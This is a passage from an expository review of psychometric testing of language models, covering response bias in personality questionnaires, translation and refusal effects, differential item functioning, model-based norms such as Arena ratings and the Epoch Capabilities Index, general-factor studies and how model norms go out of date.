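The same models took a questionnaire on dark personality traits. GPT-3.5 scored higher than people on sadistic cruelty, which could look like a safety problem, but it probably doesn't have this trait or honesty-humility in the human sense. Its dark-trait scores correlated positively with its honesty-humility scores, at about 0.4, whereas the correlations among people were between −0.33 and −0.57. GPT-4's correlations were weakly negative, as theory predicts, so a researcher who looked only at total scores might have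 considered the questionnaire valid for GPT-4.

### Variation within one model and between models

These factor studies treat one model as a population, a weakness that Peereboom and colleagues acknowledge. The Big Five describe differences between people, so one person who filled in the questionnaire 400 times might not produce five factors either.

*Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* avoids this weakness by treating each of its 56 models as one test taker. It compares them with 20,993 people on a 300-item Big Five questionnaire, using each test taker's average answers to the forward and reversed items before any flipping. If test takers differ mainly in the trait, those with high averages on forward items have low averages on reversed items, and the correlation is negative. If they differ mainly in how readily they agree, both averages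 rise together and the correlation is positive. Under this model, the share of the differences due to response bias is

share = (1 + ρ) / 2

where ρ (rho) is the correlation between the two averages. For neuroticism, ρ was −0.82 among people and +0.68 among models, so response bias accounts for 9% of the differences among people and 84% among models. Across the five traits, the share was 9–16% for people and 81–90% for models.

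Some models agreed too readily and others disagreed too often, so the agreement bias of the three models from 2023 doesn't hold for all models. Five of the 56 models gave the same answer to every item, but all the correlations were still positive after removing them.

The bias also explains how a questionnaire can look reliable without measuring a trait. Among 29 personality and risk measures, those with few or no reversed items had an alpha between 0.85 and 0.96. On balanced measures, the answers were almost unrelated and alpha became negative.

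Most of the models had open weights and between one billion and 70 billion parameters. The ten proprietary models, including Claude and GPT-5.4 models, had about half as much response bias on average, though still more than people. The study therefore gives weaker evidence about the best current models than about small open ones. It is still the strongest evidence here against using human personality norms, because it compares differences between models with differences between people.

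### Refusals and translations

A norm table assumes that the test taker answered the questions. For *AIPsychoBench* (2025), Xie, Ma and colleagues gave six models 777 questions from 21 psychological scales. With the original wording, only 70% of the answers were valid on average, ranging from 50% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 87% for Gemini 2.0. Otherwise, the models typically said that an AI can't have such a preference or gave a noncommittal answer.

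When a model doesn't answer some items, researchers can leave those items out, but the remaining ones may not represent the scale. Sühr and colleagues scored non-responses as neutral in their 2023 study, which pulls a model's score toward the middle of the scale. Xie and colleagues raised the share of valid answers to 90% by asking models to act as someone taking a psychological test. This prompt shifted scores by only a few percent of the maximum on average, but it means the norms apply to a role the model plays.

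Translation can change scores too. Xie and colleagues compared seven other languages with English on 112 subscales and found differences of 5% to 20.2% of the maximum score on 43 of them. The largest difference was in Arabic, on a subscale about basing one's self-worth on God's love. Even a difference of 5% is 0.25 points on a five-point scale, which would move an average test taker to the 66th percentile if the standard deviation were 0.6.

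These differences don't prove that the items work differently across languages. A model's character may actually change somewhat from one language to another. Translation errors could also contribute, since the translations were done by software and two researchers checked only a sample. Whatever the cause, a model has no single native language in which its score is correct.

### Do the scores predict behaviour?

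Human questionnaires are useful partly because their scores relate to what people do. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, tested this for sexism, racism and morality. They gave 17 models an established questionnaire on each and compared the scores with the models' behaviour on ordinary tasks:

- For sexism, the models wrote reference letters for men and women, and the researchers counted words linked to gender stereotypes.
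- For racism, the models recommended neighbourhoods to white and Black users, and the researchers compared how well off those neighbourhoods were.
- For morality, the models gave advice on everyday dilemmas, such as whether to oppose someone in authority.

Scores on the questionnaires correlated with one another as expected. Models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores (a correlation of 0.47), respect for authority correlated with benevolent sexism (0.43), and concern for fairness correlated negatively with hostile sexism (−0.37). But all three questionnaires had weak or negative correlations with the behaviour they should predict. For sexism and racism, the models with the lowest scores tended to show more bias in their letters and recommendations. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, had a low sexism score but often described women as warm and generous in reference letters.

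Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt statements about women or Black people trigger behavior learned in safety training, while a request for a reference letter doesn't. Safety training could also explain part of the expected pattern among the questionnaires, because a model that rejects offensive statements would score low on both sexism and racism.

The results are imprecise, since a correlation of 0.47 across 17 models has a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 0.78. The study also uses only one kind of task for each construct, and counting stereotyped words is a narrow measure of sexism. It still gives serious reason for caution about choosing a model by its questionnaire score, because the model with the lowest score may be one of the more biased.

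### Whether the comparison is a mistake in principle

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that treating a model's score on a human test as strong evidence of a human-like trait is an "ontological error". They compare this to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm, where the monitor may show a number but a reading of zero would not mean the robot was dead.

Developers estimate a test's loadings from people, and those loadings may not hold for models. For an item about being inventive, the loading on open-mindedness was 0.60 among 470 people and 0.25 in 100 questionnaires from GPT-4. Squaring these loadings shows that open-mindedness explains 36% of the variation in people's answers and 6% of the variation in GPT-4's. The construct itself may also not apply to models, because personality theory describes how people differ in thinking, feeling and behaving. A system without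 a human body or social life may differ from other systems in quite different ways.

The position paper also rejects the common argument that a model has a human-like personality because its average scores are close to people's. Human averages on the Big Five Inventory-2 lie between 2.89 and 3.66 on a five-point scale. A system that strongly agrees with every item on a balanced scale scores exactly 3, so its scores would look like an ordinary person's even though it didn't respond to the content of any question.

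This is a good argument against taking scores at face value, but it doesn't show that the comparison is impossible. Clinicians compare patients with brain injuries to norms from healthy people, so a test taker doesn't have to belong to the norm population. The GPT-4 example compares how people differ from one another with how one model's answers vary when it repeats the test, and 18 of the 60 items dropped out because the model's answers to them never varied. Sühr and colleagues accept that nobody can prove that models lack personality, and they would allow human interpretations of scores if new validation supported them. The "error" is therefore to assume equivalence without evidence. They don't object to benchmarks that only rank models.

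Lin points out that a poor factor structure may mean that the questionnaire suits models badly, not that they lack the construct. A model that gives arbitrary ratings to statements about itself might still choose consistently between actions in realistic scenarios. Researchers have begun to write questionnaires for models, as in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026). However, a redesigned test can't use the old human norms, so calculating a model's percentile among people would require a new human sample.

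Another reply is that scores can describe behaviour without having a human meaning. *From Prompts to Constructs* calls this behavioural characterization, and Lin recommends labels that fit it, such as "response-organization tendency" instead of conscientiousness. On this reading, a human percentile describes only the answers. A model's ratings can be higher than those of 84% of people whether or not the model has the trait. This may be enough for someone who wants to know how a chatbot will answer similar questions. Predicting anything beyond the questionnaire requires separate evidence, which Jung and colleagues looked for and didn't find.

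### Ability tests and differential item functioning

Ability tests avoid some of these problems because their answers are right or wrong. Agreeing with everything earns no credit, and a score of 42 means the model answered 42 problems correctly, however it did so. It is less clear what that score implies about its performance on other problems. Human norms are useful because people with the same score tend to have similar abilities elsewhere, but a person and a model with the same score may not.

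Researchers look for such differences item by item. Differential item functioning (DIF) occurs when test takers of equal ability from different groups have different chances of answering an item correctly. In its uniform version, as *Evaluating LLM-Generated Q&A Test* (2025) explains, the item's difficulty shifts by the same amount at every level of ability. A common check is a logistic regression:

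log(P / (1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁θ + β₂g + β₃θg

P is the chance of a correct answer, θ is ability, and g is 0 for people and 1 for models. If β₂ is not zero, the item is easier or harder for models than for equally able people. If β₃ is not zero, the item separates strong from weak test takers better in one group than in the other. These two differences correspond, respectively, to unequal intercepts and unequal loadings in a questionnaire.

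Suppose an item has a discrimination of 1, and people of a certain ability have a 50% chance of getting it right. If the item's difficulty is one unit higher for models, a model with the same ability has a 27% chance. A few items with differences like this hardly change the score on a long test, especially if some are harder for models and others are harder for people. But many differences in the same direction would make the model's percentile among people wrong.

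A check for differential item functioning (DIF) needs an estimate of ability that is fair to both humans and models. Researchers usually get one from anchor items, which they assume work equally well in both groups. If every item is one unit easier for models, perhaps because the whole test was in their training data, the regression shows no DIF and the models look more able. For the same reason, the regression misses a tendency to agree with statements when a questionnaire has no reversed items.

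An item can show DIF without being faulty. Maeda and Lu (2025), in *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, analysed 42,180 items for American school tests in English and mathematics. Many of the words associated with DIF reflected subtopics the test was meant to cover. If a group is relatively weak in one topic, an item on that topic shows DIF even though it belongs in the test. Models' uneven abilities could easily have this effect. Removing all such items would make the comparison look fairer by leaving out the areas where people and models differ most.

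Item difficulty can shift between languages even when all the test takers are models. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compares translated versions of two benchmarks with the English originals. On average, 48.3% of the items in MGSM, a set of mathematics problems, showed significant differential item functioning (DIF), as did 31.8% of those in MMLU, a test of knowledge. The MMLU figure for Swahili was 69%. Across both benchmarks, the average shift changed the chance of a correct answer by about 22 percentage points for a model whose ability matched the item's difficulty. An analyst therefore can't assume that item difficulties estimated in one language hold in another.

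### Whether people and models find the same items hard

If a test measures one ability in the same way in people and models, the items that are hard for people should also be hard for models. Several studies find some agreement:

- *Predicting Human Psychometric Properties Using Computational Language Models* (2022) estimated item difficulties separately from people's and models' answers. The two sets of estimates were correlated in most categories, with a correlation of 0.61 for questions about quantifiers, words such as "all" and "some".
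- In *HUME* (2025), the average correlation between human and model performance was 0.52 across 19 combinations of task and language. For individual models it ranged from 0.30 to 0.57.
- *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled* (2025) used garden-path sentences, which lead readers toward a wrong interpretation at first. People and models ranked the six experimental conditions similarly, and larger models matched the human order of individual items more closely.

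Agreement in these studies is far from complete. A rank correlation of 0.52 leaves nearly three quarters of the variation in ranks unexplained. HUME also compares whole tasks, which can rank similarly even when the items within them don't.

*Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (2025) found that models did much worse on Japanese quiz questions whose answers had no Wikipedia entry of their own, while people did about equally well either way. A model's quiz score, unlike a person's, therefore partly reflects how well Wikipedia covers the answers. The human results came from contests with buzzers, but that difference in testing conditions doesn't obviously explain why a missing Wikipedia entry would matter only to models.

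*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) is weaker evidence against shared difficulty. It studies models that grade short answers and finds no reliable link between how much human graders agreed with one another and how well the models graded. But graders can disagree about an easy question if its marking rules are vague, so their disagreement isn't the same as difficulty for a test taker.

*The Shared Word* (2026) found that models were generally more accurate on Dutch word puzzles that more people solved. Aya Expanse 32B got 18% right when all three human answers were wrong and 47% when all three were right. But GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that all three people got wrong. How hard a puzzle is for people therefore does little to predict which ones the strongest models will fail. This isn't in itself differential item functioning (DIF), since a more able test taker should solve more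 of the hard items.

Agreement on the order of items also doesn't guarantee that their difficulties match. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reviews attempts to estimate difficulty from models' answers instead of people's. The models' answers preserve much of the human order, though the extent varies widely between tests. In one case, the typical error was 1.90 on items whose difficulties ranged from −2 to 2. If those difficulties were evenly spread, assigning every item the middle value would give a typical error of about 1.15.

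Part of such an error may reflect a difference in ability. If models find every item easier by the same amount, they may just be better at the test, and human norms could still apply. The part that varies from item to item is a problem for norms, because it makes a model's percentile depend on which items the developer chose.

Some errors on ability tests also come from how a model answers. Lin describes a test in which GPT-4 had to recognise social blunders. It failed when asked whether a character knew something, but succeeded when asked whether the character more likely knew or didn't know. GPT-4 could apparently work out the answer but avoided committing to it. Comparing its score with human norms would have made its caution look like a lack of social understanding.

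### What would show equivalence

*From Prompts to Constructs* lists five sources of evidence about what a test measures: its content, the processes behind the answers, their internal structure, their relations to other variables, and the consequences of using the scores. The items in a personality questionnaire would first have to make sense for a model. "I like to go to parties", for example, assumes that the respondent has a body and a social life. Models should also answer nearly all the items without a special prompt to prevent refusals.

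Researchers would then give the same balanced questionnaire to a large sample of people and a large sample of distinct models. The intended structure should fit each group, and it should fit almost as well when the loadings have to be equal across groups, and again when the intercepts or thresholds do too. If only a few items fail, researchers could remove them and recalculate the norms from the original human answers. Neither of the factor studies above could test for equal loadings or intercepts, because the models' answers didn't fit the basic structure. Even the 56 models in *Apparent Psychological Profiles* are a small sample for these tests.

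The same score should also predict the same behaviour in a model as in a person. A correlation between score and behaviour among models isn't enough for human norms to apply, because models and people could each show a strong correlation and still behave differently at the same score. On a sexism questionnaire, for instance, a model and a person with equal scores should write about equally biased reference letters on average. A buyer could then rely on the score without making the mistake Jung and colleagues warn about, deploying a biased model because it did well on a questionnaire.

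Evidence about the processes behind test scores may be easier to get from models than from people. The position paper points out that researchers can change a model's parameters, data or context and check whether its scores change as theory predicts. If a change makes a model more outgoing in many ordinary conversations, its extraversion score should rise, while its scores on unrelated traits should stay about the same. Training the model on the questionnaire itself wouldn't be a valid test, because it could raise the score without making the model more outgoing in conversation.

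Evidence that an ability test measures the same thing in people and models should include results on new items that can't have been in the training data, with both groups tested under the same rules. Differential item functioning (DIF) should be small on most items and shouldn't consistently favour either group. People and models with equal scores should do about equally well on other tasks that depend on the same ability. If a recognisable set of items still shows DIF, such as quiz questions whose answers have no Wikipedia entry, researchers can report those items separately instead of combining all items into one percentile.

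## Using other models as the reference population

Comparing a model with other models avoids the question of whether a test measures the same thing in people and machines, because the norms include no human scores. It also suits a buyer who is choosing between chatbots and doesn't care how they compare with the public. Researchers can standardise scores within the set of models they tested, estimate ratings from head-to-head votes, or fit one scale across many benchmarks. Each method places a model relative to others, but nobody has yet defined the population that those models should represent.

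### Standard scores within a tested set

The simplest method is to apply the z-score formula to whatever models the researcher tested. Suppose 25 models average 60% on a benchmark, with a standard deviation of 8 points. A model that scores 72% then has a z-score of 1.5, which is about the 93rd percentile if scores are normally distributed.

This correctly describes the model's position among those 25, but the result would change with a different choice of models. If the researcher replaced five models that scored 50% with five that scored 70%, the mean would rise to 64% and the standard deviation would fall to about 7. The same 72% would then have a z of about 1.15, which is the 88th percentile.

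### Ratings from head-to-head votes

Arena is a website where people enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. When it launched, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) described a rating system borrowed from chess, called Elo. If models A and B have ratings R(A) and R(B), the chance that A wins is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A)) / 400))

Two models with equal ratings each win half the time. A lead of 100 points gives a 64% chance of winning, and a lead of 400 points gives 91%. The predictions depend only on the difference between ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every rating wouldn't change them. Arena multiplies its estimates by 400 and then adds 1,000 to bring them into the familiar range of chess ratings, a step it calls "purely cosmetic".

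Elo updates ratings after each result, which suits chess players, whose strength changes. In December 2023 LMSYS announced that it was moving to the Bradley-Terry model, which uses the same kind of formula but estimates all the ratings together from all the votes. Arena says Bradley-Terry is also easy to extend with other features of an answer, and it uses such features to separate the effect of style from the rest of a model's rating.

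A rating gap is less sensitive to the choice of models than a percentile. If the formula holds, the gap between A and B stays the same however many weak models join the site. But the formula assumes a single number describes each model's strength. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 60% of the time. If each pair gets the same number of votes, all three models get the same rating. If ten near-copies of B then join, A's rating rises and C's falls, so A ranks above C even though people still prefer C's answers to A's.

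Arena has clearer rules about its population than most leaderboards. According to its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena lists only publicly available foundation models from their original developers, not the thousands of modified copies made by others, and only after at least 1,000 votes. It can retire a model when a newer version appears or when several companies offer cheaper and strictly better ones. It samples public models roughly evenly and reweights the votes to correct for the remaining differences. The company, then called LMArena, has published the ranking code.

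The rules also let developers test several unreleased variants anonymously. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) criticised undisclosed private testing and selective reporting of scores, and found that retiring models, often without announcement, made the rankings less reliable. Choosing the best of several results inflates a rating even if nobody cheats. If a company tests ten equally good variants and each rating has a standard error of 10 points, the highest of the ten will on average be about 15 points too high. That can move a model up several places on a crowded leaderboard. Arena now marks such a score as preliminary until the released model has enough new votes, which should reduce the problem.

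An Arena rating also depends on a human population, the people who visit the site, and on the prompts they enter. A model that lawyers prefer for legal work could have a mediocre rating if few visitors ask legal questions.

### One scale for many benchmarks

Head-to-head votes measure preferences. To compare models on tasks with correct answers, researchers have to combine benchmarks, but few models have taken all the same ones, and old benchmarks become too easy. The research organisation Epoch AI deals with this in its Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method, which is closely related to item response theory:

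score(m, b) = σ(α(b) × (C(m) − D(b)))

C is the capability of model m, D is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α is the benchmark's slope. They correspond to ability, difficulty and discrimination in the IRT formula, and σ(x) is short for 1 / (1 + exp(−x)).

For example, the paper estimates a capability of 1.77 for GPT-4o and 2.65 for GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, their expected scores would be 33% and 88%.

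Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Overlapping results connect the benchmarks and reduce the effect of the missing scores. Scores from a model tested on both an old and a new benchmark help show how much harder the new one is, which allows comparisons between models that have no benchmark in common. The researchers left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer.

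The data can't determine where the scale starts or how large its units are, because the predictions stay the same if every capability and difficulty rises by the same amount, or if they all double and the slopes halve. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, rather than by using a group of test takers. For the public index, Epoch AI rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

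Like AI IQ, Epoch AI's index has no norm sample, so a score of 130 only means "about as capable as Claude 3.5 Sonnet", even though the scores look like IQs. Epoch AI compares the index to an IQ test because both are meant to measure a broad ability.

Unlike ordinary IRT, the index uses each benchmark's overall score instead of the answers to individual questions. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would therefore roughly double its weight, even though the questions and answers were the same.

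A single capability number also hides a model's strengths and weaknesses on particular kinds of task. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images and where Gemini models did better than predicted. The formula explained 71% of the variation on average across benchmarks with more than 25 scores, so it works well as a summary but can mislead a buyer who needs a model for one kind of task.

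### The AIQ Benchmark

The visual problems that Galatzer-Levy and colleagues wrote after their WAIS-IV study are part of a larger test for models, the AIQ Benchmark. It has 428 items in nine subtests, of which three are visual, two cover verbal reasoning and four cover working memory.

The test's working memory subtests go far beyond human limits. A model sees a sequence of digits, or of digits and letters, and chooses the option that repeats, reverses or sorts it correctly. The sequences have between 2 and 1,600 elements, while the corresponding Wechsler subtests stop at eight or nine. The wrong options contain small errors, such as two swapped digits, so a model can't succeed by matching the general pattern.

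Galatzer-Levy and colleagues describe the test as normalised against the distribution of model performance, but their main results are percentages of correct answers and odds ratios relative to one model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. They publish neither a mean and standard deviation for a population of models nor a table of percentiles. The AIQ therefore works more like a scale with a fixed reference point than like an IQ.

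The odds ratios come from a statistical model that allows for differences in difficulty between subtests and between items.

| Model | Odds ratio | Reversing a sequence | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 1 (reference) | 39% | 96% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.7 | 56% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.4 | 67% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.2 | 89% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 32.0 | 100% | 98% |
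| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.9 | 100% | 99% |

An odds ratio of 51.9 means that on an item Gemini 1.5 Flash has a 50% chance of getting right, Gemini 3.1 Pro has a 98% chance. This average combines very different rates of improvement. The odds ratio between the oldest and newest models, calculated directly from the percentages of correct answers, is about 86 for balance-scale problems with pictures but only about 3 for spotting missing details.

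The test has already lost much of its ability to distinguish between new models. Gemini 3.0 Flash and 3.1 Pro answered every working memory item correctly, so even sequences of 1,600 elements can't show which is better. The vocabulary subtest was too easy from the start, since rare words were barely harder for models than common ones. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues expect the current items to be too insensitive for future models and recommend new items and periodic re-norming against reference models.

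### A reliable ranking that doesn't predict behaviour

A test written for models can also produce stable rankings of something that hardly matters. Juan Manuel Contreras examined this in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, using 300 questionnaire items he wrote about chatbot behaviors such as refusing harmless requests, agreeing too readily with users and adding disclaimers. Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times, each time in a new conversation.

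The 240 items with ordinary rating scales produced five factors, which Contreras calls responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. The questionnaire is excellent by the usual internal checks. Cronbach's alpha was at least 0.93 for every factor, the factors were nearly identical in the two halves of the data, and the models ranked in almost the same order in both sets of runs. A test developer could easily turn these scores into norms for the 25 models.

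Contreras then compared the scores with behaviour. The 25 models each answered 20 ordinary user prompts five times, giving 2,500 responses. A group of 151 people rated 300 of these for the same five qualities, and three language models rated all of them. Across the models, the questionnaire scores correlated with the human ratings at an average of only 0.09 (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.18).

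Careless raters aren't the main reason that people's ratings disagree with the questionnaire. Human and model raters agreed moderately, with an average correlation of 0.51, and people's ratings of guardedness were the most reliable of the five. Yet questionnaire scores for guardedness correlated at −0.14 with those ratings. If scores follow a bell curve, Llama 4 Maverick's own answers put it at about the 37th percentile of the 25 models for guardedness, while people's ratings put it at the 97th. Claude Opus 4.6 was at about the 2nd percentile by its own answers, but people rated it slightly above average.

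Verbosity was a partial exception, with a correlation of 0.40 between questionnaire scores and human ratings. The confidence interval is wide (−0.18 to 0.70) because 25 models are too few to measure one correlation precisely. Despite the positive correlation, models with higher verbosity scores on the questionnaire did not write noticeably longer answers.

The results are stronger evidence against a moderate average relationship than against a relationship for any single factor. The change of format from rating scales to open conversation could also explain part of the gap. When Contreras asked about the same tendencies through short scenarios with four possible actions, the models' order was unrelated to their order on the rating scales. Either way, a company looking for a cautious chatbot shouldn't choose one by its percentile on the guardedness scale.

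Contreras also found that the questionnaire's responsiveness scores correlated at 0.53 with ratings from language models but only 0.18 with ratings from people. A researcher who used only models as judges could have concluded that this scale predicts behaviour.

### The general factor in models

Overall rankings such as the Epoch Capabilities Index make most sense if models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. In people, this tendency produces a general factor that accounts for 40–50% of the variation in scores on mental tests. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) looked for a similar factor in 591 models from Hugging Face's public leaderboard.

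All the correlations between Ilić and Gignac's 12 tests were positive, averaging 0.73, compared with 0.45–0.50 among people. A general factor accounted for 66% of the variation. They suggest several reasons why this factor is stronger in models. Models don't get tired, so their scores contain less measurement error, and the tests had hundreds of questions. The tests were also less varied than a human intelligence test. Nine of the 12 came from a single benchmark, MMLU, and none tested spatial ability.

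They don't conclude that the factor is intelligence, since it could instead reflect how much models have learned. Their original theory had four narrower abilities below the general one, but it didn't fit the data, and they found only one narrower factor, which combined reading with specialist knowledge.

Near-copies of the same model could inflate such correlations. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models and removed those with nearly identical scores, those no longer on the site and one duplicate, which left 2,415. They then removed models that had similar names and the same number of parameters, which left 591. An alternative selection by hand left 1,599. All three samples gave similar results, so the closest copies don't explain the general factor. Common ancestry could still contribute to it, because each sample contained many models descended from the same few originals.

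The strength of the factor also depends on which models researchers include. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, used smaller sets of better-known models and mostly found larger shares:

| Source and models | Number of models | Number of tests | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
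| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer, all models with complete data | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Krakauer, March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 4 | 92% |
| Krakauer, April to September 2024 | 7 | 4 | 80% |
| Krakauer, from September 2024 | 4 | 4 | 64% |

The methods differ, and four models are too few for firm conclusions. The drop in Krakauer's last period may reflect the arrival of reasoning models, which improved more in mathematics than in general knowledge, but it could also be chance. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier analysis that found separate factors for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning in 29 models.

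Krakauer also explains why mixing old and new models strengthens the factor. Developers build each model to improve on earlier ones, so old models do badly on everything and new ones do well on everything. Suppose two tests have a correlation of 0.4 among models of the same generation, whose scores have a standard deviation of 10 points on each test. If the generations' averages rise together on both tests, with a standard deviation of 15 points, the correlation across all generations is

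(0.4 × 10² + 15²) / (10² + 15²) ≈ 0.82

Most buyers choose between models of the same generation, where the relevant correlation is 0.4. An overall ranking therefore separates new models from old ones much better than it predicts which of two new models will do better on a particular task.

### A population of relatives

Researchers have no sampling frame for language models, meaning a list of the population's members from which to draw a sample. A list of every uploaded model would consist mostly of small, modified versions of a few originals. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, half the models had about seven billion parameters or fewer, so almost any leading commercial model would rank near the top. The same model might be only average among the current flagship models of the ten largest developers.

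Related models can also distort a percentile directly. Suppose a model outscores 60 of 100 models, which puts it at the 60th percentile. If someone uploads 40 near-copies of a weaker model, the original model outscores 100 of 140 and rises to the 71st percentile, though its answers haven't changed. If the copies are of a stronger model, it outscores only 60 of 140 and falls to the 43rd. A company could therefore raise its model's percentile by releasing dozens of weak variants of an old model.

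Researchers can prevent this by counting each family once. With one entry for the weak model and all its copies, the percentile stays at 60. But they first have to decide what counts as a copy. Ilić and Gignac describe a continuum from models with new architectures and training data, through models with substantial further training, to exact clones. Any cut-off on this continuum is a judgement. Names are a rough guide to ancestry because developers can give similar models different names. Even Arena, which excludes third-party copies, has listed successive versions of one product separately. In 2023 two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo had ratings of 1112 and 1106, which predicts a 51% win rate for the higher-rated version.

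Large samples of related models also look more precise than they are. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, call this pseudo-replication. They studied more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, many of them further-trained, merged or compressed versions of a small number of base models. A formula from survey research shows how much this can matter:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

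Here n is the number of models, k is the number in each family, and r is the correlation between the scores of models in the same family. With 4,000 models in families of 100 and a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size is about 79, well below the 200 people that EFPA regards as a minimum for most human norms. These inputs are illustrative, since the actual families are uneven in size.

Models can be dependent for reasons other than shared ancestry. Hardy and colleagues found that information about who had submitted a model accounted for about 9% of the variation relevant to rankings, more than the model's architecture or type of further training. They caution that this category also reflects differences in documentation and availability, so it doesn't measure the submitters' skill. Models from unrelated developers can also resemble one another because they learn from much of the same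 internet text.

Dependence also affects small samples. When Contreras left out OpenAI's four models, the verbosity factor changed considerably, although the other factors remained stable whichever developer he removed. Norms from those 25 models would partly reflect how many OpenAI models he happened to include.

A norm developer could choose one model per family, one per company, or all models weighted by how many people use them. Family-based norms would show how a model compares with the range of distinct systems. Norms weighted by use would show how it compares with the AI people encounter, but one or two popular products could make up most of the population. Any of these would be better than an unexplained list, provided the developer published the rules and the resulting models.

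### How quickly model norms age

Human norms also go out of date. In many countries, average scores on intelligence tests rose by about three IQ points per decade during much of the 20th century, which is known as the Flynn effect. Someone of average ability who took a test with norms collected 20 years earlier would therefore score about 106 instead of 100. Publishers correct for this by testing a new norm sample every decade or two.

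Model norms can go out of date within a year or two. Suppose the models in a norm sample average 50 on a test, with a standard deviation of 15. A model that scores 70 has a z of 1.33, which is the 91st percentile. If a later set of models averages 75, with a standard deviation of 10, the same score has a z of −0.5 and falls to the 31st percentile.

The average rose by 25 points, or 1.67 of the original standard deviations. This equals 25 IQ points, a gain that would take more than 80 years at the rate of the Flynn effect. Changes of this size are realistic for models. On the AIQ Benchmark's pattern problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) scored 51 percentage points higher than Gemini 1.5 Flash (2024).

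Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models' capability rose by 0.55 units a year, about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. When they wrote in late 2025, the top ten models were within about 0.2 units of one another, or roughly four months of progress at that rate. A percentile among leading models could therefore be out of date by the time a journal published it.

Models also tend to reach a benchmark's ceiling within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. If models on an old benchmark average 96% with a standard deviation of 1 point, one percentage point, or two answers on a 200-question test, can move a model from the 50th percentile to the 84th.

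### Dated norms, fixed anchors and re-norming

The easiest remedy is to date the norms. A model at the 91st percentile of models released in 2024 keeps that rank however good later models become. These norms suit historical comparisons, but they don't help a buyer decide whether a 2024 model is still competitive.

Re-norming answers the buyer's question by replacing the reference population regularly, perhaps every three months. But percentiles then no longer show progress. If every company's models improve at the same rate, a company's models can stay at the 50th percentile for years while their abilities grow enormously. A model that hasn't changed appears to get worse, which may confuse anyone who monitors a deployed system by its percentile.

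Fixed anchors make it possible to measure change. The Epoch Capabilities Index fixes GPT-5's score at 150, so progress appears as scores above 150, and an old model's score doesn't fall just because better models are released. The index needs two anchor models because a single anchor sets the position of the scale but not the size of its units. The AIQ Benchmark's odds ratios need only one anchor because the statistical model already determines their units.

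Anchored scores can still change. Epoch AI estimates all capabilities and difficulties together, so new results can slightly change the score of a model with no new data, and Epoch AI says it may revise the anchors. The set of benchmarks has also grown, from 38 in the paper to 41 in Epoch AI's later overview of the index. Anyone who quotes a score should therefore include the date, as they would with a percentile.

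An anchor also has to remain available. Researchers can't give a new test to a model that its developer has withdrawn, so models with downloadable weights make safer anchors than those available only through a company's service. Unlike the people in a human norm sample, a saved model doesn't age or learn the answers to a test that leaks after its training. But an anchor eventually becomes too weak. GPT-2 would score zero on a benchmark of research mathematics, and so would many better models, so its score wouldn't help measure how hard the benchmark is.

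Test publishers solve a similar problem by reusing questions, as NCBE does for the bar exam. *Educational Measurement* (2026), a handbook of testing methods, lists this among its designs for linking tests. Researchers can also give the new test to some of the old models, since a saved model can be run on any number of tests without fatigue affecting its scores.

Each such link adds some error. If each link has a standard error of 0.1 capability units and the errors are independent, a chain of five links has a standard error of about 0.22, or roughly five months of progress at the rate Ho and colleagues estimated. New benchmarks are a particular weakness because the few models tested on them mostly score close to zero. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of these benchmarks for that reason.

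Re-norming and anchoring work well together. A developer could keep an anchored scale for measuring change and publish a new percentile table for it every few months, with one entry per model family. In the earlier example, the report for the unchanged model would give the same anchored score on both dates, with a percentile of 91 on the first and 31 on the second. A reader could then see that the model had not got worse and that its competitors had improved.

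## Putting people and models on one scale

An anchored scale can include people as well as models if both groups answer the same questions. Researchers use people's answers to estimate how hard each question is. They then give the questions to a model and find the position on the human scale that best explains its answers.

### How shared questions link two groups

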